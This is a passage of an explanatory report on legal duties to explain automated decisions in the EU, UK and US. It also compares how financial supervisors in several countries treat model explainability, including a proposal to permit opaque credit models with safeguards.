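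Górski finds the required content vague, because "logic" could mean anything from a statement that the lender used AI to a set of mathematical formulas. But he treats the GDPR, which has similar wording, as an important guide to interpreting the directive, so courts will probably look to *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. The directive also requires lenders to base the assessment on relevant and accurate information about the consumer's finances. A borrower who discovers a mistyped income can therefore object to the assessment as well as the explanation.

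Article 86 of the AI Act also covers decisions that a human helps to make. It applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. A recruiter who reads an AI ranking and then rejects a candidate would have to explain both the ranking and how she used it.

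Annex III includes recruitment, creditworthiness, and risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance, but it excludes systems for detecting fraud. A customer whose bank closed her account after a fraud alert would have no claim under Article 86, although the GDPR might help her if the closure was automatic. Article 86 also excludes systems used in critical infrastructure. It applies only to the extent that no other EU law already provides the same right, and Górski concludes from this that it does not apply to credit scoring at all. However, the words "to the extent" may let Article 86 apply where the other laws have gaps. It probably matters most in hiring, where the credit directive is irrelevant and a recruiter's involvement often rules out the GDPR right.

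### Whether the Digital Omnibus delays Article 86

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, which were due to begin on 2 August 2026. The Parliament and Council said they postponed the duties because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up national supervision. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the duties now begin in December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and in August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I.

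Article 86 does not appear to have been postponed. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, the new dates apply to Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so it should have kept the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026.

One reason people will probably have to wait in practice is that Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk are in Article 6, which is in the postponed part. Article 6 exempts some of the systems listed in Annex III, such as those that perform only a narrow procedural task, so a candidate cannot show that a system is high-risk just by pointing to that list, even though it is already public and Article 86 refers to it.

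The other reason is a transitional rule in Article 111. It exempts those who operate a high-risk system that was in service before a cut-off date, unless the system's design changes significantly after that date. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*, a guide from another law firm, indicates that the cut-off has moved with the new deadlines. If so, an employer using a recruitment system today is exempt until 2 December 2027, and after that until somebody substantially redesigns the system. Systems intended for public authorities must eventually comply in any case.

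The better reading is therefore that the Omnibus did not change the date Article 86 applies but delayed its effect. A candidate whom an employer rejects in December 2026 has a weak claim under Article 86 and should rely on the GDPR if the decision was automated. Even an employer willing to explain the decision might lack the information to do so, because the Omnibus also postponed the provider's duty to give deployers what they need to interpret a system's output.

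### The United Kingdom

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which have been in force since February 2026. EU law prohibits significant automated decisions, with three exceptions, while UK law now generally allows them if the organisation has safeguards in place. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnicity.

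A decision counts as solely automated under Article 22A if no human was meaningfully involved in it, and the organisation must consider how far profiling determined the result. This should prevent a lender from escaping the rules by having an employee approve every refusal without reading it. As safeguards, Article 22C requires the organisation to provide information about the decision and let the person make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Article 22D lets ministers add detail by regulation.

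Article 22C refers to "information" about decisions and does not mention an explanation. The UK version of Article 15 still lets people ask for meaningful information about the logic involved. How much they will get is less certain than in the EU, because both CJEU rulings came after Brexit, so UK courts may consider them but do not have to follow them. A UK credit agency could therefore still argue, as SCHUFA did, that only its clients make decisions.

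Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights is dissatisfied with the protection people have. Its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (September 2026), draws on more than 70 written submissions and ten sessions of oral evidence. The committee found that AI systems are opaque, so it is unclear why they produce their results, and that people often do not know AI is affecting them. The second problem does more to undermine a right that people must ask to use, because someone unaware of an automated decision has no reason to request an explanation of it.

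The committee described the law as "patchy and confused", with many regulators but no single body to coordinate them. It criticised large technology companies for passing liability to deployers, who are often less able to find or prevent the harm. It called for a dedicated AI Bill and a new regulator. These recommendations to the government do not change the duties in Articles 22A to 22D.

### Whether technical explanations meet the legal standard

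Organisations that have to explain a black box usually use the methods described earlier, such as SHAP, LIME and counterfactuals. Several legal scholars doubt that the results satisfy these laws. Górski warns of a "regulatory fiction", in which a company formally complies with transparency rules but the person learns nothing useful. He argues that technical methods describe how a system reached its result, while the law should demand a justification of it. In his view, a bank should not justify refusing a loan merely by citing a score, just as a judge cannot justify a ruling merely by reporting that an expert witness had decided the matter. The bank should set out the facts, the relevant legal and contractual provisions, and an argument that leads from them to the decision.

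He bases part of his case on research in which people shown the output of SHAP, LIME and similar methods were unsure what to make of it. Lawyers, who were used to facts and chains of argument, received passages of text in which the software had marked the most influential fragments. Tax lawyers also found such explanations unlike anything they normally worked with. This is good evidence against sending customers the raw output of these tools, but weaker evidence against sending them a plain letter that a lender has written using them.

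Other scholars reach similar conclusions for different reasons. SmarterArticles reports that a 2026 systematic review by Benjamin Fresz, Elena Dubovitskaya and Marco Huber found that most of the academic literature meant to connect law with explainable AI fails to do so. Better research might fix that. *An Uninterpretable Right* raises the more basic objection that legal and machine reasoning do not match. On this view, even the counterfactuals that the CJEU accepted do not supply a legal justification. Suppose the invented lender also refused everyone from a certain district. It could truthfully tell an applicant, "We would have accepted you at another address", but that would not justify the rule.

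The best reply to the critics is that an explanation exposing a bad rule would still give the applicant an excellent reason to complain. The CJEU tied the right to an explanation to a person's ability to contest a decision, and did not require the company to prove in the explanation that the decision was right. Once applicants know the rule, they can challenge it under discrimination or credit law. Górski reasonably argues that applicants also deserve to know why a lender considers its rule sensible, and European guidelines he quotes expect organisations to say why they consider the data they use pertinent. This supports adding a justification to the explanation, but the applicant would still need the explanation to know which rule to challenge.

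*Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026) distinguishes between methods that extract information from a black box and methods that put this information into a form suited to the reader. SHAP only extracts information, so it may still be useful for compliance even if laypeople cannot read its output. The paper ranks the methods by their potential for compliance, comparing the properties each one offers with those the AI Act requires. It also notes that the law does not always demand a fully personal explanation, and may let an organisation write for an average customer.

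Clear presentation alone does not make an explanation adequate. In *The explanation dialogues* (2025), legal experts found technical explanations hard to understand and lacking in information. Better presentation could make such explanations easier to understand, but it would not supply the missing information. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), Edwards and Veale argued in 2017 that even an accurate attribution is not meaningful to someone who cannot use it to contest, correct or object. The refused applicant's SHAP shares, for instance, would not reveal a mistyped income, because SHAP works from the recorded data. A false attribution is also inadequate, however clearly it is worded, because the CJEU requires an account of the procedure the organisation actually applied.

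## What US law requires lenders and others to tell the people they refuse

US law gives people no general right to an explanation like the one in the GDPR. Its main requirement is that lenders tell applicants why they were refused, whether or not the lender used AI. From 1 January 2027, California and Colorado will also require organisations to tell people about automated decisions in areas such as hiring and housing.

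### The duty to give specific reasons

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), a federal law against discrimination in lending, entitles refused applicants to a statement of specific reasons. Regulation B implements the act. Its section 1002.9, as quoted in the bankers' forum thread *Reg B Adverse Action*, requires a lender to state its principal reasons. The lender cannot just cite its "internal standards or policies" or say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. The invented lender would therefore breach the rule if it wrote only "your score was above our limit".

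A lender that refuses an application must send the applicant a letter, called an adverse action notice, within 30 days of receiving the complete application. The letter must either give the reasons for the refusal or tell the applicant that she has a right to ask for them.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, states in its official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, that the reasons a lender gives must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The lender must disclose every principal reason, such as the age of the applicant's car, even if its connection with creditworthiness is unclear.

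The duty is light in other respects. The regulation does not require a specific number of reasons, but the CFPB thinks that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant, so four is the practical limit. The lender also need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it may write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence".

These rules also apply to human decisions. If an application passes the scoring stage and a loan officer then refuses it, the reasons given must come from what the officer reviewed. The notice to the man refused by a loan officer despite his 25 points would therefore have to mention his job.

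A lender that relies on another company's information must still give its own reasons for a refusal. A separate federal law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires it to disclose any credit score it used and up to four or five key factors that lowered the score. According to the CFPB's commentary, disclosing those factors does not satisfy the ECOA. If the lender refused someone because of overdue debts on her credit report, it must tell her that. A lender could hardly comply if its supplier returned only a number, but the ECOA still leaves the duty with the lender. In the SCHUFA case, by contrast, the CJEU extended the duty to the supplier.

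### Choosing the reasons from a score

When many factors contribute to a score, the lender has to decide which were the principal reasons for the refusal. The commentary describes two acceptable methods, both for systems in which applicants earn points on each factor and more points are better. In each method, the lender subtracts the refused applicant's points on each factor from the average that a group of applicants earned on it. The lender then gives the factors with the largest gaps as the reasons.

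Both methods identify where the refused applicant was weaker than the average for a group, but they use different groups. One uses applicants who scored at or slightly above the pass mark, and so only just got a loan. The other uses all applicants. Each average serves as a reference case, and the choice between them can change the reasons, as a later calculation demonstrates. The CFPB accepts either method, and any other that gives substantially similar results. Two lenders with identical models could therefore lawfully give the same person different reasons.

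Both methods are easy to apply when a score is a plain sum. SHAP then gives exactly the same gaps as the second method if its reference case is the average of all applicants, because each factor's contribution is its distance from the average. The methods are harder to apply when factors interact. For example, the invented lender adds a further 20 points for low income and high debt together, and the commentary has no rule for dividing those points between the two factors.

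The practical limit of four reasons also suits small scoring tables better than large models. Suppose an applicant scores a total of 60 points below average across fifty factors, and the four largest gaps are 4 points each. A notice listing those four would be accurate but account for only 16 of the 60 points, so the applicant could correct all four and still be refused.

### What the CFPB said about complex models

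The CFPB applied these rules to AI in two circulars. In Circular 2022-03, it said that lenders may not use complex algorithms if doing so prevents them from giving specific and accurate reasons, and that they cannot defend themselves by saying they do not understand their own models. It added that post hoc explanations only approximate a model, so a lender that uses them must be able to validate their accuracy.

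The CFPB's second circular, *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2024), warned lenders against ticking a reason on the checklists in Regulation B's sample forms if it didn't describe their real reason for a refusal. If an algorithm refused someone because of her profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably be inadequate, even if the lender believed that her profession predicted her income. A lender that had relied on details of someone's spending would probably have to say more than "purchasing history".

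The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance* page, along with a 2024 circular about the algorithmic scores that employers buy to assess workers. The three circulars were among 67 documents covered by the bureau's *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025). The general reason it gave was that its policy was now not to issue guidance, and it did not dispute what the documents said.

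The main conclusion of the 2022 circular still holds because it follows from the regulation. The regulation requires lenders to give specific reasons for a refusal, and its commentary requires those reasons to be accurate. Neither contains an exception for complex models, so a lender that cannot find out why its model refused someone cannot write a lawful notice.

Much of the 2023 circular's reasoning also still holds. Regulation B's Appendix C, which CustomsMobile reproduces, protects lenders that make "proper use" of the sample forms, and a lender that ticks the item nearest to its real reason is not using them properly. Under the commentary, it is also inaccurate to give "income" as the reason when the real reason was the applicant's profession. "Purchasing history" is harder to judge because it may be accurate but vague. A lender could now compare it with "length of residence", which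 the commentary accepts. An applicant could answer that length of residence is a single fact, while a purchasing history may contain thousands. The applicant has the better argument, but she can no longer cite a current CFPB document that supports it.

### The 2026 changes to Regulation B

In April 2026 the CFPB published a rule that changed other parts of Regulation B from 21 July. *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*, a critical account by the National Consumer Law Center, lists three major changes. The rule rejects liability for disparate impact, which occurs when a neutral policy harms a protected group without intent to discriminate. It also narrows the ban on discouraging applicants and restricts special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. The duty to give reasons is not on the list, and the CFPB's commentary still contains the requirements described above.

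The changes may nevertheless make those reasons more important. Comparing refusal rates can reveal discrimination even without explanations, but Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB's Final Rule* (2026) reports that the CFPB will no longer use such statistical analyses under the ECOA. If a lender refused everyone from a certain district, a notice giving "address" as the reason could alert applicants to a rule that the bureau may no longer look for. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) describes it as unclear whether the courts will accept the bureau's interpretation of the statute.

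### California and Colorado

Both states regulate what they call automated decision-making technology. Their rules cover lending, housing, education, employment and healthcare, and Colorado's also cover insurance and essential government services.

| | California | Colorado |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Businesses above a threshold for revenue or use of personal data | Organisations of any size doing business in the state, including nonprofits |
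| Role of the system | It substantially replaces human decision-making | It affects the outcome and is more than a minor factor |
| What the person learns about a decision | On request: the system's purpose and logic, its output and how the business used it | Within 30 days of an adverse outcome: what the organisation decided and the system's role |
| Ways to challenge it | An opt-out or a human appeal, with exceptions | Correction of wrong data, and human review where commercially reasonable |

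California's privacy regulator issued the state's rules, which took effect on 1 January 2026 (California Office of Administrative Law, *Notice of Approval of Regulatory Action*, 2025). Businesses already using such systems have until 1 January 2027 to comply with this part (Mayer Brown, 2026).

*A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) compares the two states' rules. California's do not apply if a human reviewer knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. This resembles the GDPR's limit to solely automated decisions, and means that California's rules do not cover a recruiter who properly considers an AI ranking before rejecting a candidate.

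For the decisions it covers, California's rule is closer to the European right than any other US rule discussed here. The business must explain in plain language how the system processed the person's information to produce the output. The National Law Review notes that the business may not describe the system's purpose in generic terms. California's privacy law exempts much of the data that federal financial privacy law already covers, so lenders have less to do than the list of covered areas suggests. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Publishes Draft ADMT Regulations* (2026) says that Colorado's act covers data that California exempts.

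Colorado passed a broader AI law in 2024 but replaced it in May 2026, weeks before it was due to take effect, as Morrison Foerster's *Colorado Hits Reset* (2026) recounts. The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, applies to decisions made on or after 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) warned when the bill passed that a pending legal challenge by the AI company xAI could delay it.

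The act would have helped Kyle Behm, the job applicant who scored "red" on a personality test. If the test had materially influenced his rejection, the employer would have had to tell him so within 30 days. It would also have had to tell him how to ask for the test's name, its developer and the kinds of data it used.

However, the act does not expressly require the employer to give its reasons. An employer could write, "We rejected your application, and our manager followed the test's recommendation," which describes the decision and the system's role without saying what was wrong with the candidate's answers. Reasons matter indirectly, through human review, because the reviewer must have enough information to understand the principal factors behind the output. A deployer that cannot obtain that information cannot offer a proper review, though it may still argue that a review would not be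 commercially reasonable.

The state's attorney general proposed to fill this gap in August 2026. The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Act Proposed Rules* (2026) would require notices to include the principal reasons for the outcome. Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* (2026) concludes that in practice employers could not use a tool in Colorado if its vendor could not supply the reasons for individual outputs. The rules would extend to hiring roughly what Regulation B already requires of lenders.

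Business groups object to the cost and breadth of the rules. One member of the American Financial Services Association estimated that providing notices about its own employment decisions would take four to six months of compliance work and cost over $200,000, for ten to fifteen decisions a year (AFSA, 2026). That is at least $13,000 per decision if the cost is spread over one year, although much of the work would presumably not need repeating.

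The department's revised draft, issued on 6 October, would presume that an output had materially influenced a decision if the decision-maker had reviewed the output and the outcome was consistent with it. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objected for the US Chamber of Commerce that this confuses correlation with causation, since a reviewer may reach the same conclusion independently. That is true, but the deployer could rebut the presumption with evidence of an independent review. The rule would therefore mainly burden organisations that keep no record of why their reviewers agreed with the system.

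The rules were still a draft at the public hearing on 26 October, where business groups asked for more time to comply, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. The Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* page gives 1 January 2027, the day the act takes effect, as the deadline for adopting them. Organisations should plan for a duty to give principal reasons, though they will have that duty only if the final rules impose it.

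In Colorado, a lender's federal notice meets the state's disclosure duties only if it also contains what the state requires. A notice that lists "income" and "debt" but does not mention the scoring system would therefore be incomplete.

The act excludes fraud prevention, so it would not help the customer whose bank closed her account after a fraud alert. Deployers may withhold trade secrets if they tell the person they are doing so, whereas in the EU an authority or court decides how much the person may see. Only the attorney general can enforce the act's disclosure duties. Until 2030 he must usually give an organisation 60 days to correct a violation he considers curable, unless it was knowing or repeated.

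### Two letters that pass different tests

Regulation B requires a lender to say which reasons led to a refusal. The GDPR, as the CJEU interprets it, requires an explanation of how an organisation used the person's data. The invented lender could give the reasons without explaining how it used the data, and vice versa.

Suppose it writes to the refused applicant:

> We have refused your application. The principal reasons were your income and your existing debt.

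The letter should satisfy Regulation B because both reasons are specific and describe factors that the lender scored and that led to the refusal. The lender doesn't have to add that the applicant's income was too low or her debt too high. In Europe the letter would probably fail if the decision was solely automated, because it doesn't tell her that the lender also used her credit history, or that the lender refuses people only when they have both a low income and high debt. So she can't tell that correcting either one would have been enough.

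Now suppose the lender writes:

> Our system calculated a score from your income, debt and credit history, and we automatically refuse applicants whose score is above our limit. We would have accepted you if your income had been above our low band.

This has a good chance of satisfying the CJEU, because it names the data used, includes a counterfactual and gives the applicant something to contest. But it would probably breach Regulation B, because it doesn't identify her debt as a principal reason. Debt appears only as one of three inputs, alongside a credit history that made no difference to the decision.

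A single letter could pass both tests by naming income and debt as the principal reasons, listing all three inputs and stating the rule that connects them.

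## What reviewers and supervisors must be able to understand

A lender can give refused applicants accurate reasons only if someone on its staff knows how its model uses applicants' data. In banks and insurers, that knowledge should come from model risk management, the process by which a firm approves, checks and monitors its models. Financial supervisors publish guidelines on this process, but they disagree about how well a firm has to understand a model before using it and what should happen if it doesn't.

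In a September 2025 paper for the FSI, Pérez-Cruz and colleagues reviewed guidelines from Canada, Japan, the United Arab Emirates (UAE), the UK and the US. Only a couple mentioned explainability by name, and none explicitly covered what a firm owes the customers a model affects. Explainability was still implicit in nearly every step of the process, because a reviewer who has no idea why a model produces its outputs can hardly judge whether it is sound. Canada and the US have since replaced the guidelines the paper covered.

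### From inventory to audit

Suppose the invented lender is a bank that wants to replace its table of points with a neural network. It first enters the network in its model inventory, a register of the models it uses. *Guideline E-23*, from Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), lists what firms should record about each significant model, including its version, owner, data sources, approved uses and known limitations. A model missing from the register gets no review, so nobody has the job of checking whether anyone can explain its outputs.

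The bank then rates the model's risk, based on how much business the model affects, what the bank uses it for and how complex it is. In supervisory statement SS1/23, the UK's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises banks, names a lack of explainability as one cause of complexity. The network would therefore tend to get a higher risk rating than the table, even if both decided the same loans. A higher rating brings more frequent reviews, fuller documentation and a more senior approver. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues find it somewhat ironic that explainability matters most for the models that lack it.

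The network's developers must also document its theory, assumptions, logic and limitations. For the table of points, developers could explain why low income and high debt together add an extra 20 points, and show the past loans that support this. For the network, they could describe the data, design and training, but perhaps not explain why a particular applicant scores 50. A reviewer would then know how they built the network, but not what it had learned from the data.

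People who did not build the model then validate it. The *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2), which the Federal Reserve issued with two other US bank regulators in April 2026, describes three components of validation. Reviewers assess whether the model's design makes sense (conceptual soundness), compare its outputs with what later happened (outcomes analysis), and keep checking that it still performs as expected. They need expertise, independence and enough standing in the bank to get changes made.

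Outcomes analysis works on a black box, but it is not enough on its own. If the network predicts that 100 of 2,000 borrowers will default and 104 do, that is good evidence of accuracy. However, the classifier that sorted religious posts by the word "Posting" was also accurate in testing, and a network can likewise depend on a pattern that is about to disappear. Reviewers are much more likely to catch this if they can find out what drives the outputs, so explainability matters most in the assessment of conceptual soundness.

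A committee or senior manager then decides whether to approve the model, and for what uses. Under many guidelines, directors and senior managers should understand the firm's models well enough to challenge them. Somebody must be able to tell them in ordinary language what the model relies on and when it is likely to fail, but they need not follow the calculations.

After approval, the bank monitors the model in use. Under the 2011 US guidance, business staff were expected to question a model's assumptions when its outputs did not seem to make sense. A loan officer can do that with the table, but if the network gives her an unexplained score, she can see that the result is surprising and has no assumption to question.

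Models that update themselves as new data arrive are harder to monitor, because an explanation that was true in March may be false by June. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues point out that it is unclear what counts as a change to such a model. OSFI lists changes to a model's parameters among the events that should prompt a review. Read literally, this would require a new review after every automatic update, but OSFI also lets firms define which modifications are material. A firm that sets that threshold too high could keep relying on an old review after the model has changed substantially.

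Finally, internal auditors check the process. Under SR 26-2, they assess whether the bank's practices are rigorous and whether staff follow its policies, but generally do not repeat the validation. An auditor might find that reviewers had approved twelve models without recording whether anyone could explain the models' outputs. That would be evidence of a governance failure even if all twelve worked well.

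### The US guidance of April 2026

SR 26-2 replaced SR 11-7, the 2011 guidance on which much of this practice rests. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, also rescinded its 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models and its handbook for examiners, according to its bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026). Pérez-Cruz and colleagues report that the handbook instructed examiners to assess whether banks considered explainability when rating models. If a model's conceptual soundness was hard to evaluate, someone had to determine whether the model was explainable enough for its use.

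The new guidance contains no such test and does not use the word "explainability". Its closest remark is that evaluating a model's theory may be less practical for some models than "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models". A bank could therefore validate an opaque model by benchmarking alone. Suppose the network and the old table disagree about 50 of 1,000 applicants. Benchmarking identifies those 50 people but does not show which model is right about them. To find out, the reviewer needs the reasons for the decisions, or the bank has to lend to all 50 and wait to see who repays.

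The Federal Reserve and the other agencies also state that the guidance sets no enforceable standards and that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism". They add in a footnote that supervisors may still act on violations of law, or on unsafe or unsound practices, that stem from poor management of model risk.

A US bank whose reviewers cannot explain the network's outputs has not breached SR 26-2, because SR 26-2 sets no binding requirements. But if the bank sends refused applicants inaccurate reasons because it does not know the real ones, it violates Regulation B, and its supervisor can act on that violation. Failing to understand a model that forecasts demand for cash at branches would violate no comparable duty. It could become an unsafe practice if the bank relied on the model heavily enough, but the agencies do not say how much reliance is too much.

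SR 26-2 mainly concerns banks with more than $30 billion in assets, although it may be relevant to smaller ones that depend heavily on complex models. It defines a model as a complex quantitative method and excludes simple arithmetic, as well as rule-based processes with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. The invented lender's table might fall outside that definition even though it decides every application. That would do little harm because anyone can read the table, but somebody still needs to ask whether its rule is sensible.

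The guidance excludes generative AI, such as language models, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence. The agencies call both "novel and rapidly evolving" and leave banks to choose suitable controls through their general risk management. In April they planned to ask the industry for information about its use of AI, including these systems. A bank that uses a language model to draft its refusal letters has no specific US guidance on validating the model, but the letters must still satisfy Regulation B.

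### Canada, the UK and Singapore

Canada is moving in the opposite direction from the US. Guideline E-23 takes effect on 1 May 2027, covers all federally regulated financial institutions and explicitly includes AI. It addresses explainability at five stages of a model's life. An owner proposing an AI model should consider how much explainability the use requires and whether a black box needs other controls. Good data, such as data with a documented origin, should make the outputs easier to explain. Developers need explainability requirements, which may vary with the model's purpose, its autonomy and its effect on customers. Reviewers should then confirm that the outputs are "appropriately explainable", and at deployment the firm should give the explanations to the people who need them.

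The guideline does not set a minimum. According to Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, the 2023 draft required validation to ensure that relevant stakeholders could understand the model. Under the final version, reviewers should evaluate explainability in light of the model's intended use, which leaves more to the firm's judgement.

OSFI also lets a firm approve a model with known weaknesses if it has compensating controls or if the people responsible justify using it. This is quite permissive, because the invented lender could approve its network with no extra controls if its managers wrote down why they wanted it. Other provisions limit this in practice. A high-risk model needs a more senior approver, and the firm must take remedial action if the risk exceeds what it has decided to tolerate. A lender that approved an unexplained model would at least have to record the weakness and who accepted it.

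In SS1/23, the PRA defines explainability as the degree to which people can understand a model's workings in non-technical terms. This definition includes a model's workings, which the FSI places under interpretability instead. The phrase "non-technical terms" sets a useful standard. A page of SHAP shares that only a statistician can read would do little to meet it. The PRA also expects the people who use a model to know its merits and limitations.

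Singapore's central bank, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), issued its guidelines on AI risk management on 7 October 2026. Tan (2026) reports in *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector* that they apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI, and that firms should decide how to meet them according to the nature and scale of their own AI use. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks such rules, confirms that they cover generative AI and AI agents, which the US agencies left out. MAS intends to consult firms in 2027 on whether agents need further guidance.

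Firms have to meet the expectations on oversight and risk management systems from 7 October 2027, and those on life cycle controls and staff capability a year later. MAS's November 2025 consultation draft placed transparency and explainability among the life cycle controls, according to Mondo Visione's copy of the MAS announcement, *Monetary Authority Of Singapore Guidelines For Artificial Intelligence (AI) Risk Management* (2025). A Singaporean bank may therefore have to show who is accountable for a model a year before it has to show that anyone can explain it. This order is defensible because an explainability requirement achieves little until somebody is responsible for meeting it.

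### Models from outside suppliers

The guidelines differ most over models that a firm buys. Firms often don't fully understand these models. According to Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, half of the respondents to the UK survey of AI in finance said they only partly understood the AI technologies they used, because other companies had supplied them.

The UAE has the strictest rule. Under the Central Bank of the UAE's *Model Management Standards* (2022), as Pérez-Cruz and colleagues summarise them, a bank must not consider a third-party model fit for purpose unless the bank fully understands it. Read literally, this would exclude almost every deep neural network. The standards' definitions suggest a more workable reading, because they describe "economic intuition" as a property of models whose variables and outputs make sense to experts, so that staff can explain the model and use it in decisions.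 A bank might then satisfy the rule by understanding what drives a model and where it fails, without tracing every calculation. Even on that reading, the lender that receives only one number per applicant from its supplier would have to stop using the scores.

Other supervisors accept that a buyer will know less than a developer. Japan's Financial Services Agency acknowledges that firms may have to validate a bought model on the best information available. The 2011 US guidance suggested relying more on benchmarking and on sensitivity analysis, in which a reviewer changes the inputs and observes how the output responds. Under SR 26-2, it is still sound practice for a bank to understand the model's design, development data and performance, even if the supplier withholds the code. OSFI wants firms to rate externally developed models on a standalone basis. CNA's *Financial institutions remain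 accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026) reports that firms in Singapore are accountable for AI that third parties develop, operate or provide.

A firm that does not understand a supplier's model may be unable to find the supplier's mistakes, even though it has to answer for them. The UAE's rule avoids this by allowing a bank to use a model only if the bank understands it. The rule also gives the bank a strong argument when negotiating with a supplier that wants to keep its methods secret. However, banks may lose access to some accurate models whose suppliers refuse to cooperate.

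In February 2026, the Central Bank of the UAE added guidance on how firms that use AI should treat customers. According to The National's *UAE Central Bank issues new guidelines on the use of AI* (2026), consumers should be able to request human review or an explanation of an AI decision, and firms should offer an alternative to people who do not want AI to decide their case. A bank that has already had to understand a supplier's model is much better placed to give that explanation.

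### The proposal to allow opaque models with safeguards

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues think existing guidelines are poorly suited to complex AI. A strict reading of a requirement to explain how a model reached its output would rule out deep neural networks. They therefore treat explainability as a matter of degree and would ask for more of it as the stakes rise. The highest standards would apply to models whose results a firm must explain to regulators or customers, and to models whose errors would be expensive. The Swiss supervisor FINMA already works in a similar way. It examined explainability in more depth where firms had to justify decisions to clients, employees, auditors or FINMA itself.

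For decisions in critical activities, supervisors could start by requiring models that are inherently explainable or a set of explanation methods that is informative enough, since one method may not serve every audience. They could also require developers to justify a complex model by showing how much better it performs than simpler ones under a range of conditions.

The more controversial proposal is a waiver. A firm could use a model that falls short of the explainability standard if its performance were "unambiguously and significantly better" than that of simpler models. The shortfall would have to be limited, and the riskiness of the use would count. In return the firm would add safeguards, such as:

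- frequent tests, some by outsiders, of whether the model gives consistent outputs
- continuous monitoring and human oversight
- automatic circuit breakers that stop the model in extreme or unexpected situations
- readiness to withdraw the model quickly if its performance proves flawed

The argument for a waiver is that a ban also harms people. If an opaque model predicts losses better, a bank barred from using it will misjudge more loans, and customers and depositors may bear part of the cost. Requiring intuitive results can also exclude correct ones. Dutch supervisors noted that AI may estimate credit risk better than traditional models yet fail a European requirement that such estimates be "plausible and intuitive".

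Pérez-Cruz and colleagues are more cautious about models that calculate how much capital a bank must hold against losses. They suggest allowing opaque models only for certain kinds of risk, or setting a stricter floor under their results than the international Basel III rules do. Suppose the standard method requires £100 million of capital, the opaque model calculates £60 million and the floor is 80% of the standard figure. The bank would have to hold £80 million. The supervisor need not know why the model produced £60 million, because the floor limits the damage if that figure is too low.

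### The case for refusing them

Supervisors have long objected to black boxes in capital calculations. In 2001 the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, wrote that a black box gives no confidence in its ratings if the bank's own staff understand it poorly. The International Association of Insurance Supervisors (IAIS) similarly suggested in 2025 that insurers could consider a simpler model when an AI model's risks are high or the tools for explaining it have limitations. They could also use complex models only to challenge and refine traditional ones.

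That last option deserves more attention than it usually gets. The invented lender could keep deciding by its table, run the network alongside it and have a loan officer review the cases where the two disagree. It would gain some of the network's accuracy and could still explain every decision, provided the officer recorded her own reasons.

Opponents of the waiver can also dispute its premise that complex models predict better than interpretable ones. OSFI and the Global Risk Institute suggested in 2023 that this may not always be true, which agrees with Rudin's findings on tabular data. If they are right, few lending models would qualify for a waiver based on performance.

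The safeguards themselves are less reassuring than they look. Suppose few people in one district repaid their loans while a local factory was closed. The factory has since reopened, but the network learned from the old loans and still refuses nearly everyone who lives there:

| Safeguard | What happens |
|---|---|
| Consistency tests | The network passes, because it refuses the same applicants every time |
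| Monitoring of repayments | The refused applicants never borrow, so the lender has no repayments to compare with the predictions |
| Human oversight | The loan officer sees a high score with no reason attached and has little basis for questioning it |
| Circuit breaker | It does not trip, because refusing people from the district is normal for this model |

Anyone reading a table of points would notice a penalty for living in that district. With the network, somebody would have to think of comparing refusal rates by district, although good explanation tools might also reveal the pattern. The proposal requires the gap in explainability to be limited, but Pérez-Cruz and colleagues themselves note that there is no accepted measure of whether an explanation is correct or complete. A supervisor would therefore struggle to tell a limited gap from a large one.

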